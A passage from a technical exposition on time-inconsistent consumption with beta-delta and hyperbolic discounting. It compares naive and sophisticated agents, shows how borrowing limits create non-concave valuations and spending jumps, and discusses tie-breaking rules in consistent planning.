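A solver can check the sophisticated path by asking what one more unit would be worth to the self at date 0 if it handed it on. Under β-δ discounting, the self at date 1 would spend m_1 of the unit, which the self at date 0 values at βδ·m_1·u′(c_1), where u′ is the slope of u. The rest would go to date 2. Since the self at date 1 has already made u′(c_1) equal to βδ·u′(c_2), the self at date 0 values this part at δ·(1 − m_1)·u′(c_1). The two parts together must equal the worth of consuming the unit at once:

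u′(c_0) = δ·[β·m_1 + (1 − m_1)]·u′(c_1)

For θ = 2 the bracket is 0.5 × 0.586 + 0.414 = 0.707, which matches (34.5/41.1)². Economists call the equation containing this bracket a generalized Euler equation. The bracket lies between β and 1, and it gets closer to β as the next self spends more.

With more dates, the calculation requires the whole list of later shares. With four dates, θ = 2 and the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the selves at dates 2 and 3 consume the same fractions of their inheritance as before, 0.586 and 1. For the self at date 1, A_1 = (1/2)/0.586 + (1/3)/0.414 = 1.658, so it consumes 0.437 of its inheritance. The shares of the stock left after date 0 that are consumed at dates 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.437, 0.330 and 0.233, which gives A_0 = 3.227 and m_0 = 0.358. From a stock of 100, the person consumes 35.8, 28.1, 21.2 and 15.0. General problems require a list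 of later utilities for every state at every date, but here one list of shares per date is enough because the shares are the same for every stock. Under β-δ discounting, even that list is unnecessary, because the solver can set B_T = 1 and work back with A_t = βδ·B_(t+1) and B_t = m_t^(1−θ) + δ·(1 − m_t)^(1−θ)·B_(t+1).

### Why naive and sophisticated agents agree under log utility

Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents with log utility consume the same amounts from a fixed stock (recounted in Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021, *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*). In the same year, he and Phelps extended this result to β-δ discounting with a constant interest rate.

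The two agents differ only in the proportions in which they expect later selves to divide the stock. Under log utility, these proportions enter only through the constant terms ln q_t, so they do not affect the value of handing on one more unit, which is the sum of the weights divided by y.

We can also think of the later selves' division as a tax on saving. With log utility and the weights above, the self at date 0 wants an even split between dates 1 and 2, but expects two thirds to go to date 1 and one third to date 2. It would give up 5.7 percent of the handed-on stock to divide the rest itself, and this percentage is the same however much it hands on. A proportional tax makes saving less rewarding, but it also leaves less for later dates, which makes each remaining unit more valuable. With log utility these two effects cancel exactly, leaving the amount saved unchanged.

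The naive agent's expectations are still wrong, since it expects to consume 25 at date 1 but consumes 33.3. Groneck and colleagues note that its choices nevertheless follow the path of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because they happen to be best replies to what the later selves do.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) shows that this common path is also the best plan for someone whose tastes never change. In the example, such a person could maximize ln c_0 + (2/3)·ln c_1 + (1/3)·ln c_2 at every date, and would consume 50, 33.3 and 16.7. These weights are attached to calendar dates, so no two selves disagree. An observer who sees only the amounts consumed therefore can't tell whether the person is naive, sophisticated or free of any conflict, although stated plans or demand for commitment devices might reveal it. The coincidence has also confused economists.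 Borissov and colleagues remark that many later authors assumed the agent in a well-known growth model by Barro was sophisticated, although Barro had in effect modelled a naive agent with log utility.

In *Over-Savings and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Salanié and Treich (2004) found that, with three periods, log utility is the only increasing, strictly concave utility function for which naive and sophisticated agents always choose the same first-period consumption. Their analysis assumes that the utilities of the dates add up. Without this assumption there are other cases, such as Selden and Wei's example √(√(c_0·c_1)) + √(c_0·c_2), in which consumption at date 0 multiplies consumption at each later date. However the later selves divide the remainder, the first self does best by maximizing the product of c_0 and the remainder, so it consumes half the stock.

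### When the sophisticated agent saves more

Groneck and colleagues extended Pollak's result to every θ, for any finite number of dates and any positive weights. At each date, the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a fraction of the stock as the naive agent if θ is above 1, and at most as large a fraction if θ is below 1. In both cases, the inequality is strict whenever the self at that date expects later selves to consume different fractions from those it would choose for them. This never happens at the last two dates, where the two agents always behave alike.

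This happens because the fraction saved rises with A_h, and the two agents expect different values of A_h. A naive self expects later selves to choose the shares q_t that it would choose for them, which are those that maximize A_h·u(y). When θ is below 1, u(y) is positive, so these shares make A_h as large as possible. The shares that later selves actually choose give a smaller A_h, so a sophisticated self saves less than a naive one. When θ is above 1, u(y) is negative, so the shares the naive self expects make A_h as small as possible. The actual shares give a larger A_h, and the sophisticated self saves more. In the example, A_0 is 0.707 for the naive self and 0.671 for the sophisticated self when θ = 0.5, and 2 and 2.061 respectively when θ = 2.

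The published proof compares the two values date by date, using Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average. With three dates, let p be the fraction that the self at date 1 will consume and n the fraction that the self at date 0 would choose for it. The sophisticated A_0 divided by the naive A_0 is then

p·(n/p)^θ + (1 − p)·((1 − n)/(1 − p))^θ.

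This is an average of the θ-th powers of n/p and (1 − n)/(1 − p), with weights p and 1 − p. The same weighted average of the two numbers themselves is 1. If θ is below 1, the power function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is below 1. If θ is above 1, the function is convex and the average exceeds 1. With more dates, the second term also contains the corresponding ratio for the next date, so the same inequality holds at each earlier date, back to the first self.

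For the self at date 0, its successors' division is as bad as a tax on saving that takes 10 percent of the stock it hands on when θ = 0.5, and about 3 percent when θ = 2. A person with the low θ readily moves consumption between dates and responds to the lower reward for saving by consuming more now, while a person with the high θ worries more about having too little later and saves more.

The discount weights determine the size of the difference but not its direction, which depends on whether the person responds to a poor division of their savings by saving more or less. With the weights 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which favor the future, and θ = 2, the naive agent consumes 29.0 at first and the sophisticated agent 28.9. This goes against a common intuition, which Groneck and colleagues set out to correct, that making naive people aware of their present bias should make them save more because they end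 up saving less than planned. They argue that the mistake is to assume that today's sophisticated self responds to naive successors, when its successors are sophisticated too. But that can't fully explain the result, because with three dates a naive and a sophisticated successor behave identically.

Earlier work made another comparison, between people whose β is below 1 and people whose β is 1, and found that present bias reduces saving. In the example, a person with weights 1, 1 and 1 would consume 33.3 at each date, less at the start than any of the agents in the table. Salanié and Treich objected to this comparison because lowering β both reduces the weight that today's self puts on the future and creates a conflict with later selves.

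To isolate the conflict, Salanié and Treich hold the first self's weights fixed and vary only the weight that the next self gives to the last date. In the example, the self at date 0 values dates 1 and 2 equally, so there is no conflict if the self at date 1 gives date 2 a weight of 1. With θ = 2, the first self then consumes 41.4. If that weight is instead 0.25 or 4, the first self consumes 40.0. With θ = 0.5, either change raises first-period consumption from 66.7 to 73.1. A larger disagreement in either direction therefore has a larger effect, with the sign that the theorem predicts. Groneck and colleagues consider the usual explanation, based on two opposing effects, incomplete because changing the weights usually changes the naive agent's saving too. This comparison avoids that problem because the naive agent's first choice stays the same.

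Salanié and Treich give a condition for general utility functions. The sophisticated agent saves less than the naive agent if prudence, −u‴/u″, is at least twice absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, at every level of consumption. For power utility, prudence is (θ + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is θ/c, so the condition holds exactly when θ is at most 1.

Whether making people aware of their inconsistency would raise their saving thus depends on θ, and the evidence on θ is mixed. In this model, 1/θ is the percentage by which consumption growth changes when the return on saving changes by one percent. Groneck and colleagues report that standard estimates of this response are around 0.5 or lower, so θ is 2 or more, while some work on financial markets uses values that put θ near 0.5. The effect may also be small. When they fitted the fixed-stock model to data on household wealth between the ages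 of 30 and 80, with θ = 2, the sophisticated agent consumed 0.8 percent less than the naive one at the start and 1.4 percent more at the end. The differences were much larger with θ = 0.5. In the three-period example, the gap in first-period consumption never exceeds 0.4 units when θ is above 1, but reaches almost 4 units when θ is around 0.3. The gap vanishes as θ grows very large, because both agents then consume a third of the stock at each date, and as θ approaches 0, because both then consume everything at once.

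### Income risk and borrowing limits

The theorem relies on linear policies, meaning that each later self consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth. If savings earn interest, so that each unit grows to R units a period later, the share q_t in the formula becomes R^(t−h)·q_t, but the fractions still don't depend on the stock. Under log utility, the interest rate doesn't affect them either. Future income that the person knows in advance and can borrow against counts as part of the stock. Groneck and colleagues extend the theorem to risky investments whose returns are independent across periods, and to Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences, which separate a person's aversion to risk from θ. In that extension, θ alone determines who saves more, and both agents invest the same proportion of their total wealth in the risky asset.

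Uncertain wages make the policies non-linear. Doubling someone's savings does not double their wage risk, so they need a smaller reserve relative to their wealth and spend a different fraction of it. A borrowing limit has a similar effect, since a person with little money may spend all of it while a richer one saves some. The current self can then influence the fraction the next self spends by saving more or less, and only a sophisticated self takes this into account.

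Groneck and colleagues computed how income risk changes the log-utility result. In their example, the weights are again 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the person expects a total income of 100, spread evenly over the three dates, with no borrowing limit apart from the need to repay. If income at date 2 is equally likely to be 80 percent higher or lower than expected, the naive agent consumes 40.8 at date 0 and the sophisticated agent 41.0. (They describe the sophisticated agent as saving more, but in their figures it consumes more.) The self at date 1 consumes about 43 percent of the expected resources it inherits, but it would consume about 76 percent of any small addition, since its reserve against the risk is already in place. The self at date 0 values that extra consumption less than consumption at date 2, so it has less reason to save than if the self at date 1 consumed only 43 percent of the addition.

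When only the income at date 1 is uncertain, both agents consume 43.7 at date 0. The self at date 1 already knows its income when it chooses, so it still spends two thirds of its total resources, and the self at date 0 can't influence that fraction. The two agents' consumption at date 0 differs most when income is uncertain at both later dates, a bad year makes another more likely, and the person cannot borrow. The naive agent then consumes 30.0 and the sophisticated agent 31.1.

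Salanié and Treich wrote that uncertainty about future income leaves their condition unchanged. Groneck and colleagues take this to mean that naive and sophisticated agents with log utility still agree under such uncertainty, which their example disproves. But part of the original argument still holds. Salanié and Treich relied on a lemma by Carroll and Kimball, which shows that if prudence is at least twice risk aversion without income risk, it is also at least twice risk aversion with it. Under log utility, prudence is exactly twice risk aversion without income risk and more than twice with it. A sophisticated agent with log utility should therefore consume more than a naive one, as the figures show. The lemma does not cover θ above 1, so a sophisticated agent with θ slightly above 1 may also save less than a naive one.

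The theorem may still be a useful guide for larger differences from 1. Groneck and colleagues also solved a model of life from age 30 to 80 with yearly periods, persistent income shocks and no borrowing. Averaged over all ages, the sophisticated agent consumed 0.22 percent less than the naive agent when θ = 2, 0.22 percent more when θ = 1 and 2.91 percent more when θ = 0.5.

Because the policies are linear, the first-order conditions in this problem also identify each self's best choice. If later consumption is a fixed share q_t of the stock y that is handed on, its utility u(q_t·y) is concave in y because u is concave. The continuation value is a sum of such functions with positive weights, so it is concave too. Each self therefore has a single best choice, and the problem has exactly one consistent plan. The continuation value may not be concave if the next self's consumption rises at an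 increasing rate with the stock it inherits.

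## When the value passed back is not concave

When the fraction that later selves spend varies with their wealth, the deciding self's problem may have two local maxima, even if every utility function is concave. Its spending may then drop suddenly as its wealth rises. Morris and Postlewaite (2020), in *Observational Implications of Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a simple example in which the essentially unique consistent savings rule has such a drop in spending. They note that a constant discount rate could not produce it.

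### Why the next self's spending rule matters

Call the decision maker in period 2 self 2, the one in period 1 self 1, and so on. Suppose that δ = 1, that savings earn no interest, and that self 2 inherits a stock x, consumes c_2 and leaves the last self with c_3. Self 1 values the inherited stock at V(x) = u(c_2) + u(c_3), and multiplies this by β when weighing it against its own consumption. If self 2 would spend a fraction m of a small addition to x, the slope of V is

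V′(x) = m·u′(c_2) + (1 − m)·u′(c_3).

If self 2 shared self 1's priorities, it would choose c_2 so that u′(c_2) = u′(c_3). An extra unit would then be worth the same in either period, so m would drop out of the formula and the slope of V would be u′(c_2). That slope falls as the person gets richer, so V would be concave.

A present-biased self 2 makes u′(c_2) equal to β·u′(c_3) instead. By self 1's weights, an extra unit is therefore worth 1/β times as much in period 3 as in period 2. A small change in how self 2 divides the stock now has a first-order effect on V, and the slope becomes

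V′(x) = u′(c_2)·[m + (1 − m)/β].

With β = 0.5, the bracket is 1 if self 2 spends all of an extra unit and 1.5 if it spends half. As the stock grows, u′(c_2) falls, but V still gets steeper if m falls quickly enough for the rise in the bracket to outweigh this. For a present-biased person, V can therefore fail to be concave when the next self's spending rises with wealth at a decreasing rate. Spending that rises at an increasing rate can cause this only if β is above 1, because the bracket then rises with m.

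The same bracket, multiplied by β, appears in the generalized Euler equation, where it acts like a discount factor that depends on the next self's behavior. Harris and Laibson (2001) derived this equation in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers* for a person with uncertain income and a borrowing limit. In their example, the person acts as if their discount rate varied between 5 and 41 percent, depending on how much of an extra unit the next self would spend.

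### A borrowing limit over four periods

Suppose a person with log utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1 lives from period 0 to period 3 and earns no interest on savings. They will receive an income of 10 in period 3 but can't borrow against it, so until then they live off an initial stock of savings.

Self 3 consumes whatever is left plus the 10. Self 2 inherits x and maximizes ln c_2 + 0.5·ln(x − c_2 + 10). Without the borrowing limit, it would spend two thirds of x + 10. For x below 20 this is more than it has, so it spends everything:

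- c_2 = x if x is at most 20
- c_2 = (2/3)·(x + 10) if x is above 20.

This rule has no jump, since both lines give 20 at x = 20. But the fraction of an extra unit that self 2 spends falls there from 1 to 2/3. Self 1's valuation of the stock, before it multiplies by β, is

- V(x) = ln x + ln 10 if x is at most 20, with slope 1/x
- V(x) = 2·ln(x + 10) + ln(2/9) if x is above 20, with slope 2/(x + 10).

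At x = 20 the slope of V rises from 1/20 = 0.05 to 2/30 = 0.067, so V is not concave, although each of its pieces is. Up to 20, self 2 consumes any addition to the stock. Above 20, a third of each addition reaches period 3, where self 1 values it twice as much as in period 2. The bracket therefore rises from 1 to 2/3 + (1/3)/0.5 = 4/3.

Without the conflict between selves, the borrowing limit would not make V non-concave. If self 2 gave periods 2 and 3 equal weight, the limit would bind up to a stock of 10, and the slope of V would be 0.1 on both sides of that point.

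### Two local maxima for self 1

Self 1 has wealth w and chooses the amount y to pass on that maximizes ln(w − y) + 0.5·V(y). The solver has to treat the two pieces of V separately.

If y is below 20, the slope is zero where 1/(w − y) = 0.5/y. Self 1 then hands on w/3 and spends 2w/3. This solution is valid for w up to 60, because w/3 must be no more than 20.

If y is above 20, the slope is zero where 1/(w − y) = 1/(y + 10). Self 1 then hands on (w − 10)/2 and spends (w + 10)/2. This is valid if (w − 10)/2 is at least 20, which requires w to be at least 50.

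When wealth is between 50 and 60, both solutions are valid, and both are local maxima. Handing on exactly 20 is the lowest point between them.

| Wealth w | Low saving: spend, hand on | Value | High saving: spend, hand on | Value | Self 1 spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 34.7, 17.3 | 6.1234 | 31, 21 | 6.1159 | 34.7 |
| 54 | 36, 18 | 6.1800 | 32, 22 | 6.1794 | 36 |
| 56 | 37.3, 18.7 | 6.2345 | 33, 23 | 6.2410 | 33 |
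| 58 | 38.7, 19.3 | 6.2872 | 34, 24 | 6.3007 | 34 |

The two values are equal when (w + 10)⁴ = (320/3)·w³, which holds at a wealth of about 54.2. As wealth rises past that point, self 1's spending drops from about 36.1 to 32.1, and the stock it passes on rises from 18.1 to 22.1. Its spending doesn't return to 36.1 until its wealth reaches 62.2.

Self 1 consumes 4.0 fewer units at the drop. Self 2 consumes 3.3 of them and leaves 0.7 for period 3, where it would otherwise have left nothing. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, describe this as strategic behavior in which the current self saves enough to reach a wealth level where the next self will overspend by less.

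The jump in spending has to be downward. When wealth rises by a small amount, the value of each candidate rises by u′(c) times that amount, where c is the candidate's current spending. The high-saving candidate has the lower c and therefore the higher u′(c), so its value rises faster. Once its value exceeds the other candidate's, it remains higher as wealth increases. Self 1 is never worse off with more wealth, even though its spending falls at the jump.

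A naive self 1's spending has no such drop. The naive self expects self 2 to split x + 10 equally between the last two periods whenever the borrowing limit allows, so it spends 2w/3 up to a wealth of 30 and (w + 10)/2 above that. The sophisticated self 1 spends the same as the naive one below 30 and above 54.2, but more in between, because it knows that self 2 would consume everything it received. With a wealth of 54, for instance, the sophisticated self spends 36 and the naive self 32. The agreement between the two under log utility therefore holds only outside this range, and the drop at 54.2 brings the sophisticated self's spending back to the naive self's level.

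Non-concavity can also make a person want to gamble. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2015) show in *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* that a person at such a jump would prefer a fair lottery over next period's wealth to either of the two certain choices. In the example, self 1 could spend 34.1, halfway between its two candidates, and hand on either 18.1 or 22.1 with equal probability. Its expected continuation value would be the average of the two candidates' values, but its utility from consumption would be higher than the average of their utilities because u is concave. The gain here is small, equivalent to about 0.2 percent of self 1's current consumption.

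### Comparing the candidates

A first-order condition alone isn't enough for the solver to choose between the candidates. At a wealth of 58, both satisfy the generalized Euler equation. In the low-saving candidate, self 2 spends all of an extra unit, so the effective discount factor is 0.5 and 1/38.7 = 0.5/19.3. In the high-saving candidate, self 2 spends two thirds of an extra unit, so the factor is 2/3 and 1/34 = (2/3)/22.7. Both candidates are local maxima, so checking the second derivative doesn't help either.

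The solution a program finds may depend on where it starts. If it works upward from low wealth and uses each solution as the starting guess for the next, it can stay with the low-saving candidate until that candidate disappears at 60. The computed spending rule then drops from 40 to 35 at that point. If it works downward from high wealth, it can stay with the high-saving candidate until 50, and the computed rule then drops from 33.3 to 30 there. Both rules satisfy the first-order condition, but each uses the wrong candidate for part of the range.

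At a wealth of 58, mistakenly choosing the low-saving candidate lowers self 1's utility by only 0.0135 units, equivalent to about 1.3 percent of its current consumption. But self 0, which gives periods 1, 2 and 3 equal weight, values the resulting consumption 0.156 units lower, a loss more than ten times as large. If the solver passes this error back, the error may also distort the choices of earlier selves.

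The remedy is to find every local maximum and every corner, and then compare their values:

1. Divide the range of stocks that the current self can hand on at every point where a later self's rule has a kink or a jump. In the example, the only such point is 20.
2. Within each piece, find all the points where the slope is zero. Discard any solution that lies outside the piece for which the solver derived it. If a piece isn't concave, search the whole of it, because it may contain several peaks.
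3. Add the corners: spending everything, spending as little as possible, and the ends of each piece. At a jump, check the value on both sides and at the point itself.
4. For each candidate, follow the later selves' actual rules to the end and calculate the current self's objective, including β. Choose the candidate with the highest value.
5. Repeat this for every state. Where the best candidate changes, find the exact state by setting the two values equal.

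In step 4, the solver must compare ln c_1 + 0.5·V, not ln c_1 + V. Without the factor β, the solver would choose the high-saving candidate at a wealth of 52, because it would be using self 0's preferences instead of self 1's.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor make this kind of comparison in a problem with no last period. They calculate what a person with some wealth above the debt limit would get by running it down to the limit in two periods or in three. Each route relies on a different prediction about the next self, so the person can compare them only by their total payoffs. The paper uses the result to find levels of wealth at which the person would rather keep their wealth where it is than begin either route.

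### Why the trouble starts two steps back, and how it spreads

Self 3 consumes everything, so self 2 faces the concave function ln(x − c_2 + 10). Self 2's objective therefore has a single peak, and its spending rises continuously with wealth. The borrowing limit puts a kink in this spending rule, but the kink does not harm self 2. Working backward from self 3, self 1 is the first to face a later self whose spending rule is kinked and whose priorities differ from its own, so its spending is the first that can jump. The problem therefore cannot arise in a model with only two periods, and Laibson and Maxted list using such models among the ways economists have avoided it.

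The jump may start earlier in life. If the income of 10 arrives in period 2 instead of period 3, self 2 always spends two thirds of its total resources and self 1 faces a concave V. But the borrowing limit now binds for self 1 when its wealth is below 10, which puts a kink in self 1's rule. The non-concavity then first appears in self 0's valuation.

Once one self's spending jumps, the self before it has a harder problem. In the original example, self 1 is indifferent between its two candidates at a wealth of 54.2, but self 0 isn't. When spending drops from 36.1 to 32.1, self 1 loses 0.118 units of utility from its own consumption. It counts only half the gain in periods 2 and 3, and that half exactly offsets the loss. Self 0 counts all of the gain, so its valuation jumps up by 0.118. Self 0 therefore has a reason to leave enough for self 1's wealth to reach 54.2, and its best choice may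 depend on which candidate self 1 takes when indifferent.

In longer problems, a kink or jump at one level of wealth produces a kink or jump in the previous self's valuation. That self's spending then changes abruptly at a higher level of wealth, since it needs enough both to consume and to pass on the critical amount. In the example, self 2's kink at 20 leads to self 1's jump at 54.2. If income arrives every period, each self's borrowing limit may also add a kink. Laibson and Maxted describe how small waves in spending at low wealth develop into large drops at higher wealth. In their simulated household with yearly periods and β = 0.5, a windfall of one penny can reduce a year's spending by about 40 percent.

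This problem can persist even far from the last period. Chatterjee and Eyigungor study a model with an infinite horizon, a constant income, β below 1 and interest that exactly offsets δ. They prove that if the debt limit always leaves the person some positive wealth, no Markov equilibrium has a continuous savings rule. They start by supposing that the rule is continuous. A person close to the debt limit borrows up to it at once, while a slightly richer person stops short of it, so the rule has a kink. Someone about to hand on exactly the wealth at that kink would gain by handing on a little more, because the next self would save part of the addition. They would therefore skip over the kink, and the savings rule would jump, which contradicts the assumption.

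### Conditions that prevent it

**Linear policies** remove the cause, as in the cake-eating problem. The policies in the example would be linear if the person could borrow against the 10. Self 2 would always spend two thirds of x + 10, so V would be 2·ln(x + 10) plus a constant, and self 1 would always spend (w + 10)/2.

**A β close to 1** makes the conflict smaller. In the example, the slope of V rises at the kink by a factor of 2/(1 + β), which is 1.33 when β = 0.5 and 1.05 when β = 0.9. With β = 0.9, self 1 has two local maxima only between wealth levels of about 22.8 and 23.5, and its spending drops by about 3 percent instead of 11. A higher β shrinks the jump but doesn't eliminate it, because the factor exceeds 1 for every β below 1. In simulations with income risk, the jumps can disappear. Laibson and Maxted recount that Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman found strong irregularities in a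 1998 study only when β was below 0.8, and so used 0.85, although they thought the experimental evidence pointed to about 0.6.

Enough randomness smooths out the kink. Suppose self 2 receives a random gain or loss before deciding, drawn uniformly from between −a and a. Self 1 doesn't know whether a given stock will put self 2 above or below 20, so it averages V over a range of width 2a. In the example, a = 2.2 is enough to remove the drop in self 1's spending, although the averaged V still isn't concave. With a = 5, the averaged V is also concave.

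The amount of income randomness needed to remove the jumps depends on β. Chatterjee and Eyigungor computed savings rules for a person with an average income of 1, a 5 percent interest rate and β = 0.98. Without income shocks, the rule had many jumps. When the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.01 it had fewer, and at 0.02 they could see none. When they lowered β to 0.96 and kept the standard deviation at 0.02, the jumps returned.

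The timing of uncertainty also matters. A shock that arrives before the next self decides smooths out the kink in the value the current self expects. Uncertainty about income that arrives after the next self's decision can have the opposite effect, because it tends to make that self spend a smaller fraction of each extra unit as its wealth rises.

The data limit how variable income can be, so a modeler can't add whatever noise the solution needs. But Laibson and Maxted argue that models with long periods understate the real noise, because shocks average out within each period. If periods shrink from a year to a week, income per period falls to 1/52 of its former size, but the standard deviation of independent shocks falls only to about 1/7. Noise is then about seven times as large relative to the amounts each self controls. With β = 0.5, their household's spending jumped with yearly and half-yearly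 periods but was smooth with periods of about two weeks. They also defend shorter periods on psychological grounds, citing experiments that find a sharp drop in the weight on later rewards within minutes to days. However, they show that without noise, irregular solutions can persist however short the periods are.

A strong aversion to uneven consumption is a less dependable safeguard. Harris and Laibson (2003), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, cite their earlier work as showing that irregular spending occurs only in a limited range of cases, notably when θ, the curvature of power utility, is well below 1. But that work assumed random income, whereas the example has no uncertainty. In the example, spending jumps under log utility (θ = 1), and with θ = 2 it still drops by about 8 percent, from 18.9 to 17.4, at a wealth of about 32.3.

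Harris and Laibson credit O'Donoghue and Rabin with pointing out that wholly naive consumers avoid these irregularities, but that consumers who are even partly aware of their future bias do not. In the example, if self 1 expects self 2 to have a present bias of b instead of the true β, it thinks the slope of V rises at the kink by a factor of 2/(1 + b). The rise disappears only if b = 1, meaning that self 1 expects no bias.

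### Indivisible choices and weights that depend on the stakes

A later self may also face an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to retire or buy a house. Suppose self 2 has a stock x, can pay 10 for a course that will add 1 unit of utility in period 3, and consumes the rest immediately. By self 1's weights, the course is worth taking if ln x − ln(x − 10) is at most 1, so x must be at least 15.8. If self 2 agreed, the slope of V would rise from 0.06 to 0.17 at that point, because an extra unit is worth more when self 2 has 10 fewer to consume. An indivisible choice can therefore make V non-concave even when the selves agree.

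With present bias, the kink becomes a jump. If β = 0.5, self 2 takes the course only if the immediate loss is at most 0.5, which requires a stock of at least 25.4. At that stock, self 2 is indifferent, but self 1 counts a gain of 1 in period 3 against a loss of 0.5 in period 2, so its valuation jumps by 0.5. The solver can handle such cases by finding self 2's best plan for each option and selecting the one self 2 prefers. It should then value that plan using self 1's weights.

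Non-concavity can also come from the discount weights if they depend on the amount at stake. In Noor and Takeoka's (2026) *Supplementary Appendix for "Constrained Optimal Discounting"*, a person can give a future reward more weight by using limited mental capacity, and does so more readily for larger rewards. If the capacity required rises with the square of the weight, and the person has capacity to spare, the weight they choose is proportional to the reward's utility. The discounted value is then proportional to the square of that utility. With u(c) = c^0.6, which is concave, the discounted value is proportional to c^1.2, which is convex. Noor and Takeoka's savings results assume parameters that rule this out by keeping the exponent below 1.

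But even then, the next self's spending rule can have a kink. When the capacity limit starts to bind, the marginal value of saving drops abruptly (by half in the squared case). Over some range of wealth, the next self therefore saves a fixed amount and consumes any extra wealth, much as self 2 does below its borrowing limit. Above that range, it again saves part of any extra wealth, and the slope of an earlier self's valuation may jump up for the same reason as in the borrowing example.

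The capacity limit also affects indivisible tasks. Noor and Takeoka consider a person who can do a task at each of dates 0, 2 and 4. Each task means giving up a small reward now for a larger one at the next date. They find parameters for which the person does the task at dates 0 and 4 but skips it at date 2. The date-2 self knows that the date-4 self will earn a reward. That reward already takes up some of the date-2 self's capacity, so another adds too little to justify the immediate sacrifice. The date-0 self does the task because it knows that the date-2 self will skip it and, in the example, date 4 is too far away to get much of its attention. Without the capacity limit, a person who would do a single task on its own would do all three.

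## Ties between solutions, and problems with no solution

In the four-period example with a borrowing limit, self 1 is indifferent between spending 36.1 and spending 32.1 when its wealth is about 54.2. This tie matters even though it occurs at a single level of wealth, because self 0 decides how much self 1 inherits, and for a range of starting stocks self 0 does best to leave exactly this amount.

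### Self 0's choice

If self 1 inherits w and is below the tie, the last three selves consume 2w/3, w/3 and 10. Above the tie they consume (w + 10)/2, (w + 10)/3 and (w + 10)/6. Self 0 gives these three periods equal weight, so before multiplying by β it values w at

- F(w) = 2·ln w + ln(20/9) below the tie
- F(w) = 3·ln(w + 10) − ln 36 above it.

At the tie, the second value is higher by 0.118.

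From a starting stock of W, self 0 maximizes ln(W − w) + 0.5·F(w). The slope is zero at w = W/2 on the first piece and at w = 0.6W − 4 on the second. The second value is above the tie at 54.2 only if W is more than about 96.9. With a smaller stock, self 0 would rather consume any unit beyond the tie than leave it to self 1, so the best point on the second piece is its lower end, at the tie. The table assumes that self 1 makes the thriftier choice there.

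| Starting stock W | First piece: spend, hand on | Value | Second piece: spend, hand on | Value | Self 0 spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40, 40 | 7.7770 | 25.8, 54.2 | 7.7022 | 40 |
| 90 | 45, 45 | 8.0126 | 35.8, 54.2 | 8.0294 | 35.8 |
| 100 | 50, 50 | 8.2233 | 44, 56 | 8.2769 | 44 |

The two candidates are equally good at a starting stock of about 87.4, where self 0's spending drops from 43.7 to 33.2. Between 87.4 and 96.9, self 0 passes on the tie amount and spends every extra unit.

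If self 1 instead breaks the tie by spending 36.1, self 0 has no best choice with a stock of 90. It gets 8.0252 by handing on 55 and 8.0278 by handing on 54.5, and the value approaches 8.0294 as the amount falls toward the tie. At the tie itself, the value drops to 7.9702, which is worse than handing on 45. So for every amount above the tie, self 0 prefers a slightly smaller one that is still above the tie.

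The same is true for any stock between 87.4 and 96.9, and also if self 1 tosses a coin to break the tie. Self 1 must therefore make the thriftier choice in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, although it gains nothing by doing so.

### Strotz's rule and what it assumes

Strotz's definition of a consistent plan contains a tie-breaking rule. If a later self is indifferent between two actions, it would carry out either one. Both actions therefore belong to plans that the person "will actually follow", and the earlier self may pick the one it prefers. If the self immediately before the tie is also indifferent, the choice passes to the self before that.

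Other tie-breaking rules can give very different answers. If the Johnny Depp movie in week 4 of the movie coupon example is worth 16 instead of 13, with β = 0.5, the week-3 self is indifferent between going at once, for 8, and waiting, for half of 16. If it goes, the week-2 self compares 5 with 4 and goes, and the week-1 self compares 3 with 2.5 and goes. If it waits, the week-2 self compares 5 with 8 and the week-1 self compares 3 with 8, so both wait. The person sees the mediocre movie in week 1 under O'Donoghue and Rabin's assumption that people act when indifferent, and the Depp movie in week 4 under Strotz's rule. Both plans are subgame-perfect equilibria.

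Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, describes consistent planning as backward induction plus this tie-breaking rule, and gives an example in which the rule decides what the person does today. The conflict in the example comes from new information, not from discounting. An urn holds 90 balls, of which between 1 and 30 are amber, between 2 and 15 are blue, and the rest are green. The person judges each plan by its lowest possible expected payoff. A safe action pays 0.5 if the ball drawn is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. A riskier action also pays 1 for green, but if the ball is not green, the person is told so and must then bet on amber or blue, winning 1 if the bet is correct.

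Once the person knows that the ball is not green, each bet has a worst-case probability of 1/16, so they are indifferent. Before the draw, the riskier action pays at least 75/90, or 0.83, if followed by a bet on amber, and at least 60/90, or 0.67, if followed by a bet on blue. The safe action pays at least 0.75. The person therefore takes the riskier action if they expect to bet on amber and the safe one if they expect to bet on blue.

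Nobody can observe such expectations directly, so Siniscalchi characterizes a consistent planner by how they rank whole decision problems at the start. The ranking has to meet three conditions:

- Removing later options that the later self would strictly reject makes no difference to the person.
- If the person will be indifferent among all the options at the next decision, they rank the problem as if they could already commit to any one of them.
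- Removing inferior options from the current choice makes no difference either.

Siniscalchi proves that a person meets these conditions exactly when they rank every problem as equal to its consistent-planning solution. The second condition is the tie-breaking rule, and we can test it on the coupon. In week 2, a consistent planner values a coupon for weeks 3 and 4 at 8, the same as one for week 4 alone. Someone who expects to break a tie in week 3 by going that week values the two-week coupon at 4.

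Siniscalchi calls the second condition optimistic about a person's ability to carry out earlier plans. He keeps it separate from the first because extending the first condition to cover ties would rule out common attitudes to unknown probabilities, including those in Ellsberg's urn experiments.

The theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking of plans at each decision point, but it places no restriction on discounting. Its main limitation is that it covers only finite decision trees. In such trees, a consistent plan always exists, and the first self is indifferent among all the solutions. With a continuous range of options, neither Strotz's rule nor any other fixed rule can guarantee a solution.

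### When two earlier selves want different things

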